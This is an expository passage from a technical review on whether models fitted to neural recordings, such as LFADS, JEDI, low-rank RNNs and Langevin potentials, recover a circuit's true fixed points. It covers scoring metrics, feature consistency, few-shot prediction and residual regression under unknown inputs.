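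Versteeg and colleagues simulate recordings by running a network through many trials, picking hidden units at random, and using their scaled activity as the firing rates of simulated neurons, which spike at random. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 neurons, as in a typical recording from an electrode array, but PhaseCodedMemory has 600 neurons that fire about twice a second, as in the hippocampus. The fitted model receives the spikes of some neurons and must predict the rates of all of them. The simulated spikes don't feed back into the network, so these data can't be used to test dynamics that depend on the timing of individual spikes.

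Fixed points are easiest to interpret in the first two datasets, because the inputs are constant within each phase of a trial, although the fixed points still depend on the phase. Dinc and colleagues trained a network to remember two bits and found four stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, but an input to one channel removed two of them. In RandomTarget and PhaseCodedMemory, the inputs change continuously, so a fixed point calculated for any one input describes the flow field only for a moment.

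### Reconstruction, simplicity and input accuracy

The Toolkit has scores for each of the three failures. For reconstruction, it uses rate R² when the true rates are known. When they are not, it uses co-smoothing, which measures how well the model predicts the spikes of neurons it did not receive:

(L_model − L_mean)/(n ln 2).

L_model is the log-likelihood of those spikes given the predicted rates, L_mean is their log-likelihood if every neuron always fired at its average rate, and n is the number of spikes. The unit is bits per spike. For example, if a neuron is silent half the time and fires at twice its average rate the other half, a perfect prediction of its rate scores 1 bit per spike.

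A model is simple if it has no features that the true system lacks. State R² measures simplicity when the true latent states are known. The alternative, cycle consistency, measures how well a linear map can recover the model's latent states from its predicted log firing rates. Latent activity that does not affect the predicted rates lowers this score.

Cycle consistency is less sensitive to small invented features than state R². For example, a model might have one correct latent dimension and one invented dimension that the readout ignores. If the invented dimension is uncorrelated with the correct one and has a tenth of its variance, state R² is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Cycle consistency is 1 − 0.01/1.01, or 0.99, because its published formula weights squared errors by variance, which counts the variance twice. Versteeg and colleagues also warn that an invented feature can go undetected if it changes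 the predicted rates very slightly.

Input R² measures how well a linear map can predict the true inputs from the inferred ones. Unlike state R², it falls when the model misses a true input but not when it infers extra ones. Versteeg and colleagues gave their models the right number of input channels, which leaves less room for extra inputs, but nobody knows that number for a real circuit.

None of these scores compares flow fields. The Toolkit also includes dynamical similarity analysis, which fits a linear rule to the recent history of each system's activity and measures how much the two rules differ after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. Versteeg and colleagues describe it as a test of whether features such as fixed points match one to one. But the analysis uses only trajectories, so a false fixed point that no trajectory approaches can't affect the result.

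### Good scores with wrong dynamics

To study the effect of model size, Versteeg and colleagues fitted neural differential equations with 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 or 64 latent dimensions to the three-bit data. They trained five models of each size and supplied the true inputs. The smallest models underfitted. As the number of dimensions grew, state R² and cycle consistency fell, because the larger models had more latent activity with no counterpart in the trained network. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of small deviations, came closest to the true value in models with 8 to 16 dimensions. At those sizes, reconstruction had stopped improving and simplicity was starting to fall.

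Across the 35 models, cycle consistency correlated closely with state R², and co-smoothing correlated closely with rate R². This is encouraging for recordings in which the true states and rates are unknown. But the models ranged from 2 to 64 dimensions, and much of the correlation could arise because the measures all depend on model size. The result therefore doesn't show that cycle consistency can identify the better of two models of the same size.

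The clearest result about fixed points comes from LFADS models, in which a "generator" provides the dynamics and a "controller" infers the inputs. Versteeg and colleagues varied the penalty for inferred inputs that depart from a prior that inputs are sparse. Some models inferred inputs that resembled the state of the network, as û did in the one-bit example. A stronger penalty raised input R² until the models began to underfit.

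Two of these models had latent activity almost identical to that of the trained network, but their fixed points were very different. The model with accurate inputs had the expected cube of stable and unstable points, while the model with inaccurate inputs had no fixed points at the corners and no unstable ones anywhere. Many models with very inaccurate inputs scored well on both co-smoothing and cycle consistency, so a researcher could not have told from either score that the model lacked the circuit's memory states. The penalty that worked here may not work on other data, and the Toolkit cannot measure input accuracy without the true inputs.

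Supplying the true inputs can make a model look better than it is. A linear model failed on the three-bit data but captured the broad structure of the latent activity in RandomTarget. Its inputs for RandomTarget included hand position and the length and speed of each muscle, so much of that structure could have come directly from the inputs.

On PhaseCodedMemory, the trained network distinguishes the two stimuli by the timing of an oscillation, but none of the fitted LFADS models recovered this phase code. Their latent states separated the stimuli as if the network used different average firing rates. Larger models had a higher rate R² (0.77, up from 0.68) but a lower state R² (0.92, down from 0.97), so choosing a model by reconstruction would have favoured less accurate latent states. A high state R² doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either, because even the models that reached 0.97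 missed the phase code.

Time constants can also be wrong in a model that fits well. In a Princeton senior thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, Duran Urriago (2025) applied the earlier version of the Toolkit to the Poisson-clicks task, in which the subject hears clicks at random times on the left and right and reports which side had more. Some fitted models matched the data without preserving the trained networks' characteristic time constants, which determine how much early clicks count towards the decision. Duran Urriago also found that state R² and cycle consistency were reliable only for low-dimensional models.

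### JEDI and the ring of fixed points

A fitted model may need different weights in different conditions. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) train a feedforward network to produce the weights of a recurrent network. The feedforward network receives a short list of numbers called the context vector. Training adjusts this vector separately for each trial, so the same feedforward network generates a separate recurrent network for each one.

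They tested the method on MemoryPro, the direction-memory task in MultiTask. They divided each trial into four periods (context, stimulus, memory and response) and treated each as a separate trial. With 36 directions and 20 repetitions, this gave 2,880 trials, each with its own context vector. The reconstruction had an R² of 0.94.

They searched for fixed points with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵. If this tolerance applies to the squared movement per time step, a state that just meets it moves about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per step. This is much stricter than the cutoffs in most of the studies described so far, so the points they found are unlikely to be merely slow. They report a central fixed point and an approximate ring of fixed points for the different directions, which looked much like those of the trained network. They judged this similarity from plots rather than by matching eigenvalues or basins.

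The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ring combines fixed points from many networks, whereas a ring attractor is a single system that can rest at any of many points under the same input. JEDI's plots could show a ring even if each fitted network could store only the direction of its own trial.

The form of the model also produces some fixed points automatically. Its noise-free rule is

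τ dr/dt = −r + J tanh(r),

where r is the activity and J the matrix of weights. There is no constant term, so reversing the sign of r reverses the direction of movement. Zero is therefore always a fixed point, and every other fixed point r* has a twin at −r*. If the central point in the plots is at zero, the equation guarantees it. A twin on the opposite side of the ring would look like part of the pattern, even if the trial provided no evidence for it.

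The trained network's inputs are the same in the context and memory periods, so its fixed points must also be the same. JEDI fits the two periods with different weights. Researchers could run a sharper test by checking whether those weights give the same fixed points.

In another experiment, Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a chaotic network with sine waves at ten frequencies between 1 and 10 hertz. The eigenvalues of JEDI's weights spread further along the imaginary axis as the frequency rose, and the paper presents this as recovery of the true spectral properties. But the chaotic network's recurrent weights were the same at every frequency. JEDI has no input term, so its weights had to produce a rhythm that came from outside the network. This is the reverse of the error in the one-bit example, where an inferred input accounted for activity that the dynamics had produced.

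The same ambiguity affects their analysis of monkey motor cortex, where they found stable fixed points near the ends of the neural trajectories, grouped by reach direction. A network fitted to one trajectory that comes to rest will probably have a fixed point at its end, whether the cortex has an attractor there or a steady input holds its activity in place.

### Listing every fixed point of a low-rank network

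The usual search can miss fixed points even when the fitted model is correct. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, avoid this with low-rank networks, whose weight matrix is MN′. If M and N have R columns each, and there is no noise or input, the network reduces to R equations,

τ dz/dt = −z + N′φ(Mz),

where φ gives the response of each unit. Activity outside these R dimensions decays to zero, so it adds no fixed points.

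Pals and colleagues use a φ made of straight pieces, so the state space divides into linear regions, as in Tamura and Tanaka's networks. The one-bit memory can illustrate the method. Let c(s) equal s between −1 and 1, and cut it off at those values outside that range. The rule dz/dt = −z + c(2z) then has three pieces:

- Below −0.5, the speed is −1 − z, which gives a stable fixed point at −1.
- Between −0.5 and 0.5, the speed is z, which gives an unstable fixed point at 0.
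- Above 0.5, the speed is 1 − z, which gives a stable fixed point at 1.

A solution counts as a fixed point only if it lies within the piece whose equation gives it. For example, if the rule is dz/dt = −z + c(z/2), the right-hand piece starts at z = 2, but its equation gives z = 1, so that solution doesn't count. Its mirror image, z = −1, doesn't count either, so the only fixed point is at z = 0.

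N units with one threshold each could create 2^N regions, but the activity is confined to R dimensions and can reach at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + … + C(N, R)

of them, where C(N, R) is the number of ways to choose R units out of N. For 128 units and rank 2, this is 8,257 regions instead of about 3 × 10³⁸. Solving R linear equations in each region gives a complete list. The number of regions grows roughly as N^R, so the method becomes expensive at higher ranks.

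Pals and colleagues trained a rank-2 network to remember one of eight angles and found that it had 17 fixed points, as expected for a ring of eight stable points with eight saddles between them and one unstable point in the middle. An approximate search with the same number of matrix inversions generally failed to find all 17.

Counting the fixed points can also show that a search missed some. If the units of a leaky network level off, the number of fixed points must be odd, unless an eigenvalue is exactly on the border between growth and decay. With one variable, the velocity is positive far to the left and negative far to the right, so it must cross zero an odd number of times. Degree theory extends this to any number of variables. Sussillo and Barak's search of their three-bit network found 26 fixed points, so it probably missed at least one. One for each of a cube's 8 corners, 12 edges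 and 6 faces, plus one at its centre, would make 27.

A complete list of fixed points still describes only the fitted model, including any fixed points it has in regions without data, so Pals and colleagues also tested the fitting procedure. They simulated noisy activity from the eight-angle network and fitted a second low-rank network to it, using the same inputs. The second network recovered the approximate ring. In other tests, fitted networks recovered an oscillation and the amount of noise in the dynamics, from both continuous signals and spikes.

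These conditions were favourable because the fitted network was of the same type as the one that generated the data, and any inputs were known. Low-rank structure alone does not prevent errors. In the simulations by Qian and colleagues, recording 5% of a low-rank network was enough to produce false attractors.

Allowing for noise in the dynamics can change which system the data appear to support. Pals and colleagues fitted a model with noise and three latent dimensions to one minute of 64-channel brain-wave recordings, and it matched the quality of an earlier 16-dimensional model without noise. They suggest that simple dynamics with noise can explain these data as well as complicated deterministic chaos. The two models reproduce the recording's statistics about equally well, so comparing those statistics can't determine which model's fixed points to believe.

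## Checks that need no known answer

For brain recordings, researchers usually choose the model that best predicts held-out trials or neurons, but the simulations showed that such a model can still have false fixed points. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (Zador, 2026) compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre yet predicted the planets' positions precisely for a thousand years.

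### How a wrong model can win on held-out data

Held-out spikes are noisy too. Suppose a spurious feature makes the predicted firing rates wrong by a small fraction δ. If the spikes are random draws at the true rates, the true model's log-likelihood on n held-out spikes is higher by nδ²/2 on average, but the standard deviation of this lead across samples is about δ√n. With 10,000 spikes and an error of 1%, the average lead is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1, so the wrong model scores higher in about 31% of samples. Training also produces thousands of slightly different models, which gives many wrong ones a chance to score higher than the true model.

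In simulations, Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, found that held-out likelihood did not reliably identify the model with the correct dynamics. Their model has one latent variable, which moves with some noise over a landscape of hills and valleys. Training starts from a flat landscape and gradually shapes it. The correct shape appeared partway through training, and spurious hills and valleys then grew while the held-out likelihood stayed almost level. The model with the best held-out likelihood matched the true landscape for some simulated datasets but had spurious features for others. The problem went away when they drew new spikes at every training step, which imitates unlimited data. However, even unlimited data would not reveal latent activity that the readout hides.

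### Feature consistency

To separate real features from noise, Genkin and Engel look for features that appear in two separate halves of the data. Their latent variable follows

dx/dt = DF(x) + √(2D) ξ(t), F(x) = −dΦ/dx,

where ξ is white noise, D sets its strength, and Φ is the landscape, known as the potential. The double well has Φ = (x⁴/4 − x²/2)/D, with valleys at its stable fixed points and a peak at its unstable one. A spurious bump on a slope therefore adds one stable and one unstable fixed point if it is steep enough to reverse the slope.

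Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, extended the method to trials that start in a particular state and end with a decision. The steps are:

1. Split the trials into two halves with none in common. Fit each half separately from a flat potential, and save the model after every training step.
2. Calculate the complexity of each saved model, which is how far its trajectories differ from those of a particle that diffuses freely with the same noise. Apart from a term for the starting states, this is (D/4)∫∫F(x)²p(x,t) dx dt, where p(x,t) is the probability of being at x at time t. A flat potential contributes nothing, and every added hill or valley contributes something.
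3. Pair each model from one half with models of nearly equal complexity from the other.
4. Measure how much the paired models disagree about where the latent variable will be at each time. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
5. Keep the most complex pair whose divergence does not exceed a threshold.

Real features come from the process behind both halves of the data, so both fits should develop them. Noise differs between the halves, so spurious bumps usually end up in different places. Pairing the fits by complexity is necessary because they develop the same features at different speeds. At the same training step, one might be nearly finished while the other still lacks a real valley.

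Choosing the threshold does depend on known answers. The threshold was 0.001 in 2021. A later study of monkeys used 0.0015, which it chose by fitting simulated data whose true potential was known. The divergence also gives little weight to states that the latent variable seldom visits, so the fits to the two halves can pass the test while disagreeing about those states.

A bigger obstacle is that step 2 needs a way to measure complexity. Genkin and Engel have a formula for their potentials, but they say that developing suitable measures for artificial neural networks, the source of most claims about fixed points, is an unsolved problem. Researchers can still fit a recurrent network to each half and compare the fixed points, but if the two fits disagree, they may not know whether one contains a spurious feature or the other has not yet captured a real one.

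### Decisions in the premotor cortex

*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) used feature consistency on recordings from two monkeys, T and O. The monkeys saw a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched the target of the dominant colour when they were ready. The study kept 128 of 546 recorded units from monkey T and 88 of 450 from monkey O, nearly all of them single neurons. Each kept unit fired enough spikes, had at least 560 trials, and was more selective for the chosen side than the median. Each monkey also had 15 sessions in which at least three of these neurons were recorded together.

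The model gives each neuron its own curve relating firing rate to the latent variable. All four conditions (left or right, easy or hard) share the same curves, noise and distribution of starting states, but each has its own potential. The two halves of the data were the even trials and the odd trials.

In most fits, the potential sloped down towards the correct choice and had a single barrier on the way to the wrong one:

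| | Neurons, T | Neurons, O | Populations, T | Populations, O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 128 | 88 | 15 | 15 |
| Good fits | 117 | 67 | 11 | 13 |
| One barrier in every condition | 102 | 66 | 9 | 13 |
| No barrier in at least one condition | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A second barrier in at least one condition | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top of such a barrier is an unstable fixed point. (The count also includes valleys next to a boundary, because activity has to climb out of them to reach the boundary.) The model's range ends at the two decision boundaries, where each trial stops, so the potentials do not directly show the two stable states that an attractor theory of decisions requires. Genkin and colleagues infer these states by comparison with a simulated standard decision network, which has two stable states with a saddle between them. They fitted the network's spikes in the same way and again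 found single-barrier potentials. The recordings are therefore consistent with two attractors, but another system with the same barrier and different dynamics beyond the boundaries could fit as well.

The latent variable predicted the monkeys' choices even though the fitting procedure never used them, which is the best evidence that the variable is related to the decision. The median accuracy of the population models was 89.9% for monkey T and 73.2% for monkey O, where chance is 50%. A decoder trained directly on the choices was less accurate for both monkeys.

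Feature consistency sometimes selected bad models. For one neuron and two populations, it selected models with about ten times the usual noise and very deep wells to compensate. These models had similar likelihoods on training and held-out data, so held-out prediction would not have revealed the fault either. But they predicted reaction times of about 10 milliseconds, compared with real ones of about 500. For ten other neurons and one population, the two halves gave different results for which side was correct in at least one condition, and the procedure stopped at a model that was too simple to use.

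The extra barriers in the last row of the table were usually shallow and close to the wrong-choice boundary, where there were few data. Genkin and colleagues had to leave out the easiest checkerboards because the monkeys made too few mistakes on them to provide enough data near that boundary.

### Few-shot prediction

*When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024) proposes a test for latent activity that the data do not require. The test was developed on hidden Markov models, which switch between a fixed number of states, with each neuron having a set probability of spiking in each state. The teacher model, which generated the data, has four states and cycles through them almost regularly. Dabholkar and Barak trained 400 student models, with 4 to 15 states each, on 2,000 short trials from this teacher.

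All the students predicted held-out neurons well, which gave them high co-smoothing scores. Dabholkar and Barak then tried to predict the teacher's states from each student's, and each student's from the teacher's. They could predict the teacher's states about equally well from every student, but their accuracy in predicting the students' states varied widely. All the students therefore contained the teacher's dynamics, and some had added others. One student with eight states had the correct cycle of four, plus a branch leading into it and a detour out of it. Its extra states gave the neurons the same chances of spiking as the real states did, so they did not affect its predictions. A student with ten states hardly used its spare ones, so a large model does not necessarily have this fault.

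In few-shot prediction, the researcher freezes the fitted model and fits a new readout from its latent states to a separate group of neurons, using only k trials. The score is how well this readout predicts the same neurons on test trials, averaged over different choices of the k trials.

Unnecessary states lower the score because they divide the few trials among more estimates. Suppose a neuron has the same chance of spiking at each of two time steps. With k trials, a student that treats the two steps alike can estimate this chance from all 2k observations, but one that uses a different state for each step has only k observations per estimate. An estimate from m observations lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 1/(2m) per prediction, so over the two steps the first student loses 1/(2k) and the second loses 1/k. The difference is about 0.08 with six trials but only 0.00025 with 2,000,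 which is why ordinary co-smoothing does not reveal it.

In the simulations, Dabholkar and Barak used k = 6 and considered only students whose co-smoothing score was less than 0.001 below the teacher's. Among these students, higher few-shot scores correlated strongly with fewer invented dynamics. Making ordinary co-smoothing harder, by giving the students fewer neurons to predict from, did not separate good students from bad. The few-shot result also held for linear models with continuous latent variables.

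For real data, they trained many LFADS models and many transformers on recordings from monkeys that reached through mazes. With no teacher model for comparison, they predicted each model's latent states from those of every other model of the same type. If all the good models contain the real dynamics and each adds different extra dynamics, the model whose latent states are best predicted from the others should have the fewest extras. Few-shot scores were higher for models whose latent states were predicted well from the others, while ordinary co-smoothing scores showed no such relationship. Two of the LFADS models had co-smoothing scores of 0.3647 and 0.3643 but differed clearly on this measure.

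This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the simulations. With 32 trials or fewer, the few-shot readouts for LFADS did worse than always predicting each neuron's average rate, so Dabholkar and Barak used 128. They chose this number and the strength of the readout penalty partly because these settings separated the models, which makes it more likely that some relationship would appear. The few-shot neurons were also not new, because the models had learned to predict them during training.

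The test also covers only latent states that occur in the recording. If the data come only from the right-hand well of a double-well system, two rules that differ only for x < 0 get identical few-shot scores, even if only one of them has a second stable state on the left.

### Agreement between random starts

Training a network usually starts from random weights, so another simple check is to repeat the fit from different starts and compare the fixed points. Geenjaar, Kim and colleagues ran an early version of this check on whole-brain imaging data in *Learning low-dimensional dynamics from whole-brain data improves task capture* (2023). They fitted neural differential equations with eight latent dimensions to functional MRI scans from three tasks, with more than 1,000 people and four random starts per task, and compared the eigenvalues at each fit's learned fixed point.

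For a working-memory task, the eigenvalues formed tight clusters across the four starts. The other two tasks gave less consistent results. One of the four motor fits had not converged well, and for the relational task, in which people compared the shapes and textures of objects, the search found no fixed point in one fit. In both tasks, some eigenvalues were stable in one fit and unstable in another. Geenjaar and colleagues call the eigenvalues surprisingly robust, but the fits for these two tasks imply different kinds of fixed point in the brain.

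Even the working-memory result may not describe the brain's own dynamics. Rotation around the fixed point was faster in this task than in the others, which Geenjaar and colleagues suggest is because the task showed a new question every 2.5 seconds. Their model, like JEDI, has no input, so all four starts could produce the same oscillation even if it came from the questions rather than the circuit.

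Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, report closer agreement with a method called Edwin. Edwin treats the activity at each moment as a distribution over the neurons, in which neuron i's share at time t is proportional to exp(−ΣₖZₖ(t)Yₖᵢ). Z contains the latent variables, and Y describes how each neuron depends on them. This is the maximum-entropy form, the most even distribution that matches a given set of averages. While fitting Z and Y, Edwin also selects a short equation for Z from a library of candidate terms.

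Edwin inferred highly consistent equations from ten random starts in each of several simulated systems. An autoencoder that also learns equations for its latent variables gave qualitatively different results from run to run. In one test, the data were spikes from a linear system that was still spiralling towards its fixed point when the data ended. Edwin inferred the fixed point, with eigenvalues of −0.1577 ± 0.7026i. The true eigenvalues are −0.1576 ± 0.7048i.

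The agreement between starts is a useful sign that the optimisation is well behaved. Chung and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the equations reflect the physical structure of the data, but ordinary linear regression also normally returns the same answer from any start, including the false stable fixed point it finds in the noisy double well. In the spiralling example, Edwin's library contained the correct linear terms, and Göring and colleagues showed that a correct library can make extrapolation work.

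### Errors that every fit shares

Write the estimate from fit i, for instance of an eigenvalue, as

estimateᵢ = truth + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error common to all the fits and eᵢ is specific to this one. The difference between two fits is eᵢ − eⱼ. Because b cancels, comparing fits cannot reveal it, however many there are. Feature consistency and repeated starts can therefore detect errors that come from noise or from the random start, but not errors that come from an assumption behind every fit. Unrecorded neurons cause an error of the second kind, as in the long chain, where every fit of the same kind gives a false line attractor.

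Genkin and colleagues (2021) simulated 200 trials from a potential with a constant slope, which has no fixed points, and ended each trial when the latent variable reached a boundary. With the correct likelihood, the fit recovered the slope. When they left out the term that makes every trial end at a boundary, the fit had a large false barrier near the boundary where the true potential is lowest. When they treated the activity as if it had no start or end, the fit had a shallow valley in the middle, which is a false stable fixed point.

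In both cases, the incorrect likelihood was higher for the false potential than for the true one. Models fitted to separate halves of the data would therefore tend to show the same false feature, and a longer recording would make them agree on it more closely. The false feature would also improve held-out scores if researchers computed them with the same incorrect likelihood.

The premotor study includes the missing terms, but its fits all share other assumptions, including that the potential stays constant during a trial and that the hand starts to move the moment the latent variable reaches a boundary. If either assumption produced a false barrier, the barrier could appear in both halves of the data and in all 117 well-fitted neurons of monkey T.

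Simulating data from rival theories and fitting them in the same way as the real data gives some protection against false results. The 2021 study did this with two older theories of decisions. In one, activity drifts steadily towards a choice, which corresponds to a potential with no barrier. In the other, activity jumps to a choice, which corresponds to two barriers. The method recovered the correct shape in both cases, so it does not always produce exactly one barrier. It could still produce a false barrier if the real circuit breaks an assumption that all the simulations obeyed.

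Comparing different types of model can also expose an error that all models of one type share, provided the other types do not make it too. Dabholkar and Barak pooled 75 LFADS models with 40 transformers and found that they could predict one model's latent states from another's less accurately when the two models were of different types. Models of one type may therefore share features that the other type lacks, although part of the gap could come from nonlinear changes of coordinates, which their linear predictions cannot undo.

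Few-shot prediction scores each model separately, but models that share an error can still score better if the error makes them simpler. A model with one latent variable needs fewer trials to fit a new readout than a model with hundreds. If the recorded circuit is a long chain, a model with a false line attractor could therefore score better than an accurate model of the chain.

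## Unknown inputs and trial-to-trial variability

Every fit to a recording may share the same wrong assumption about the input. A brain area receives signals from many other areas, and experimenters seldom record them all. A model has to attribute any activity it does not attribute to those signals to the area's own dynamics, so its fixed points depend on how it divides the activity between the two.

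### One ramp from three systems

Suppose that the average activity in an experiment rises steadily from zero, so that x(t) = t. At least three systems could produce this ramp:

| Rule | Input | Fixed points without the input | A deviation of 0.1 after 2 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = 1 | 1 | Every value of x | 0.1 |
| dx/dt = −x + (1 + t) | 1 + t | 0 (stable) | 0.014 |
| dx/dt = x + (1 − t) | 1 − t | 0 (unstable) | 0.74 |

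Substituting x = t gives a speed of 1 in every row, so the average trajectories are identical. The system with no dynamics of its own adds up a constant input. In the stable system, the input moves the fixed point along 1 + t, so it stays one unit ahead of the activity, which moves toward it. In the unstable system, the fixed point is at t − 1, one unit behind the activity, which moves away from it.

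Many fitting methods choose between such explanations by preferring weak inputs. Over the first two time units, the squared input totals 2 for the line of fixed points, 8.7 for the stable system and 0.67 for the unstable one. A penalty on squared input would therefore select the unstable system even if the stable one had produced the data. A researcher cannot check this choice by measuring input accuracy, as in the Toolkit's simulations, because that requires knowing the true inputs.

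Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023) raised this problem for theories of decision-making. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, describe how they built three flow fields and tuned a time-varying input for each until the average trajectories matched. According to Tolle and colleagues, the three systems represent rival accounts of a decision: decay towards a stable point while an input drives the activity, integration along a line attractor, and a double well in which the activity moves to one side by itself.

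### Following the deviations

The last column of the table shows how a single trial's deviation from the average changes over time, which distinguishes the three systems. The deviation stays the same size in the first row, shrinks in the second and grows in the third. The input does not affect the deviation, because it moves the single trial and the average by the same amount.

To turn this into a measurement, take the linear system that Nejatbakhsh and colleagues use to explain the problem:

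x(t+1) = Ax(t) + b(t) + w(t).

Here b(t) is the input that all trials of a condition share, and w(t) is noise with mean zero. The average over trials, m(t), follows m(t+1) = Am(t) + b(t), so it depends only on the sum of the recurrent and input contributions. Subtracting this equation from the one for a single trial gives the rule for the residual e(t) = x(t) − m(t):

e(t+1) = Ae(t) + w(t).

The shared input has gone. A regression of each residual on the one before it then estimates A:

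Â = ⟨e(t+1)e(t)′⟩⟨e(t)e(t)′⟩⁻¹,

where ⟨ ⟩ is an average over trials and ′ means transpose. With enough trials, researchers can do this separately at each time step. If the true rule is nonlinear, the regression approximately gives its Jacobian at the average state, provided the residuals are small.

The method allows the shared input to change over time and differ between conditions in any way, but it restricts how the input varies between trials of the same condition. That variation is part of w(t) and must be unrelated to the residual e(t) already present.

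The variance of the residuals alone is not enough to identify the dynamics. In one dimension, this variance P follows P(t+1) = a²P(t) + σ²(t), where a is the factor by which a deviation changes in one step and σ² is the variance of the new noise. If P doubles from 1 to 2, the cause could be a = 0.5 with σ² = 1.75, a = 1 with σ² = 1, or a = 1.2 with σ² = 0.56. The covariance between the two successive residuals distinguishes these cases because it is 0.5, 1 or 1.2, respectively.

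Nejatbakhsh and colleagues extended the example of Galgali and colleagues by tuning the noise as well as the input. This produced the same averages and covariances at every moment in three different systems: one with two stable fixed points, one with a line attractor and one with a point attractor. Their distance measure, which also uses covariances between different times, still separated the three. Dynamical similarity analysis did too, but only with well-chosen settings. The distance measure needs a lot of data because it uses a large covariance matrix, with 5,000 rows for 100 neurons at 50 time points. The residual regression needs only the covariances within and between neighbouring time steps.

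### Measurement noise

Spikes are a noisy measure of the underlying firing rate, and this noise biases the regression. Suppose the true residual has variance S, measurement noise adds variance R, and the true factor is λ. The noise does not affect the covariance between successive measured residuals, which is still λS, but it does raise the variance of the earlier residual to S + R. The regression therefore gives

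λS/(S + R).

If λ = 0.95 and the noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance, the estimated factor is 0.95/1.25 = 0.76. With 10-millisecond steps, a time constant of 195 milliseconds appears as 36 milliseconds. A line attractor, with λ = 1, would have an estimated factor of 0.8, and an unstable direction with λ = 1.1 would appear stable, with a factor of 0.88. Because this bias makes slow dynamics look faster, measurement noise of this kind cannot explain an estimated factor near 1.

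The cure comes from econometrics and uses an earlier residual as an instrument, a quantity related to the true residual at time t but not to its measurement noise. Instead of dividing by the variance at time t, the researcher takes both covariances with the residual at t − 1:

λ = ⟨e(t+1)e(t−1)⟩/⟨e(t)e(t−1)⟩.

With S = 1, this is 0.9025/0.95 = 0.95, the true factor. The noise drops out because no measurement is multiplied by itself. With many neurons, the same formula holds for matrices, with an inverse replacing the division.

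This works only if the measurement noise is independent across time steps. Smoothing the spikes breaks that condition because each spike then affects neighbouring steps. If smoothing gives the noise at neighbouring steps a correlation of 0.5, the estimate in the example falls to 0.84, ignoring any effect of smoothing on the signal. Using the residual at t − 2 would restore the correct value if noise at steps two or more apart is uncorrelated.

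The corrected estimate is also less precise. In the example, a regression at a single time step with 400 trials has a standard error of about 0.045. One standard error either side of 0.95 corresponds to time constants from about 100 milliseconds to nearly two seconds, a range that includes both a brief trace of the input and a useful memory. Combining many time steps narrows the range but requires assuming that the factor is constant across them.

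### Inputs that vary from trial to trial

A more serious objection is that input noise can itself be slow. Suppose that the circuit has a factor a, and that the part of its input that varies between trials has a factor ρ:

e(t+1) = ae(t) + v(t), v(t+1) = ρv(t) + new noise.

The residual regression, with no measurement noise at all, then gives

(a + ρ)/(1 + aρ).

If the circuit has no memory (a = 0), the regression returns ρ, which describes only the input. If a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, it returns 0.966. With 10-millisecond steps, the circuit's time constant is 14 milliseconds and the input's is 95 milliseconds, but the fitted time constant is 285 milliseconds.

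Using an earlier residual as an instrument does not remove this error. The estimate is 0.934 when the residual is from one step earlier and 0.918 when it is from two steps earlier, and it approaches 0.9 as the lag increases. A one-dimensional circuit with no slow input would give the same estimate at every lag, apart from sampling error, so larger differences mean that some other slow process is present.

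The check cannot show whether that process is inside or outside the circuit. Swapping a and ρ leaves the formula unchanged, and if the noise is Gaussian, it also leaves all the other statistics of the residuals unchanged. Recordings of this one variable therefore cannot distinguish a fast circuit with slow input from a slow circuit with fast input, even with unlimited trials. Hidden neurons can cause the same problem, as the unrecorded unit in the two-unit chain did.

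Models of real recordings often assume that inputs fluctuate slowly. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* models differences between trials as input biases that drift slowly from trial to trial, while the recurrent connections stay fixed. It applies this model to a session with more than 100 neurons recorded simultaneously in the anterior lateral motor cortex. The paper suggests that the biases could represent modulatory signals, for example from unobserved regions.

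A bias that lasts for a whole trial would badly distort the residual regression. Suppose that half of the residual variance comes from such a bias and the other half from fluctuations that decay by a factor of 0.5 per time step. Ordinary regression gives an estimate of 0.75, and using an instrument from one step back increases the error, giving 0.83. If the bias accounted for all the variance, both methods would give 1, and any stable circuit would look like a line attractor. Researchers could reduce this error by subtracting an average over neighbouring trials if the bias drifts slowly, but not if it changes abruptly between trials.

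*Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017) similarly concludes that it is generally hard to tell from measured activity whether correlations between neurons come from shared input or recurrent connections. The paper looks for further evidence in how the correlations change across a set of stimuli. In one of its models, internally generated noise and external signals together determine how the covariances depend on firing rates. A residual regression within a single condition lacks that information.

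### What local slopes leave open

Even a perfect residual regression gives only the slopes of the dynamics along the average path. Fixed points also depend on the velocity that the circuit's own dynamics would produce, and the slopes determine this velocity only up to a constant.

For example, suppose that the average activity moves from 0 to 1, and that the residuals give a slope of 1 − 3x² at every point on the way. Integrating this slope gives a recurrent contribution of x − x³ + c, where c can be any number, because an input lower by c would offset it and leave the activity unchanged. Without input, the circuit has fixed points at 0 and 1 if c = 0, but none in that range if c = 0.5. More trials or conditions would not determine c, because the same constant can move from the input to the circuit in all of them. Determining c requires knowing the input for at least one moment.

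Line attractors are an exception. If the slope along the direction of travel is zero over the whole path, the recurrent contribution is constant along it, so some constant input would make every point on the path a fixed point. Residuals can therefore support the claim that a circuit can hold a range of values, but they do not identify the input that makes it do so. Likewise, a slope of −1 at every state, as in the stable version of the ramp, allows only one fixed point under any constant input. Drawing that conclusion requires knowing the slope at every state, including those far from the path.

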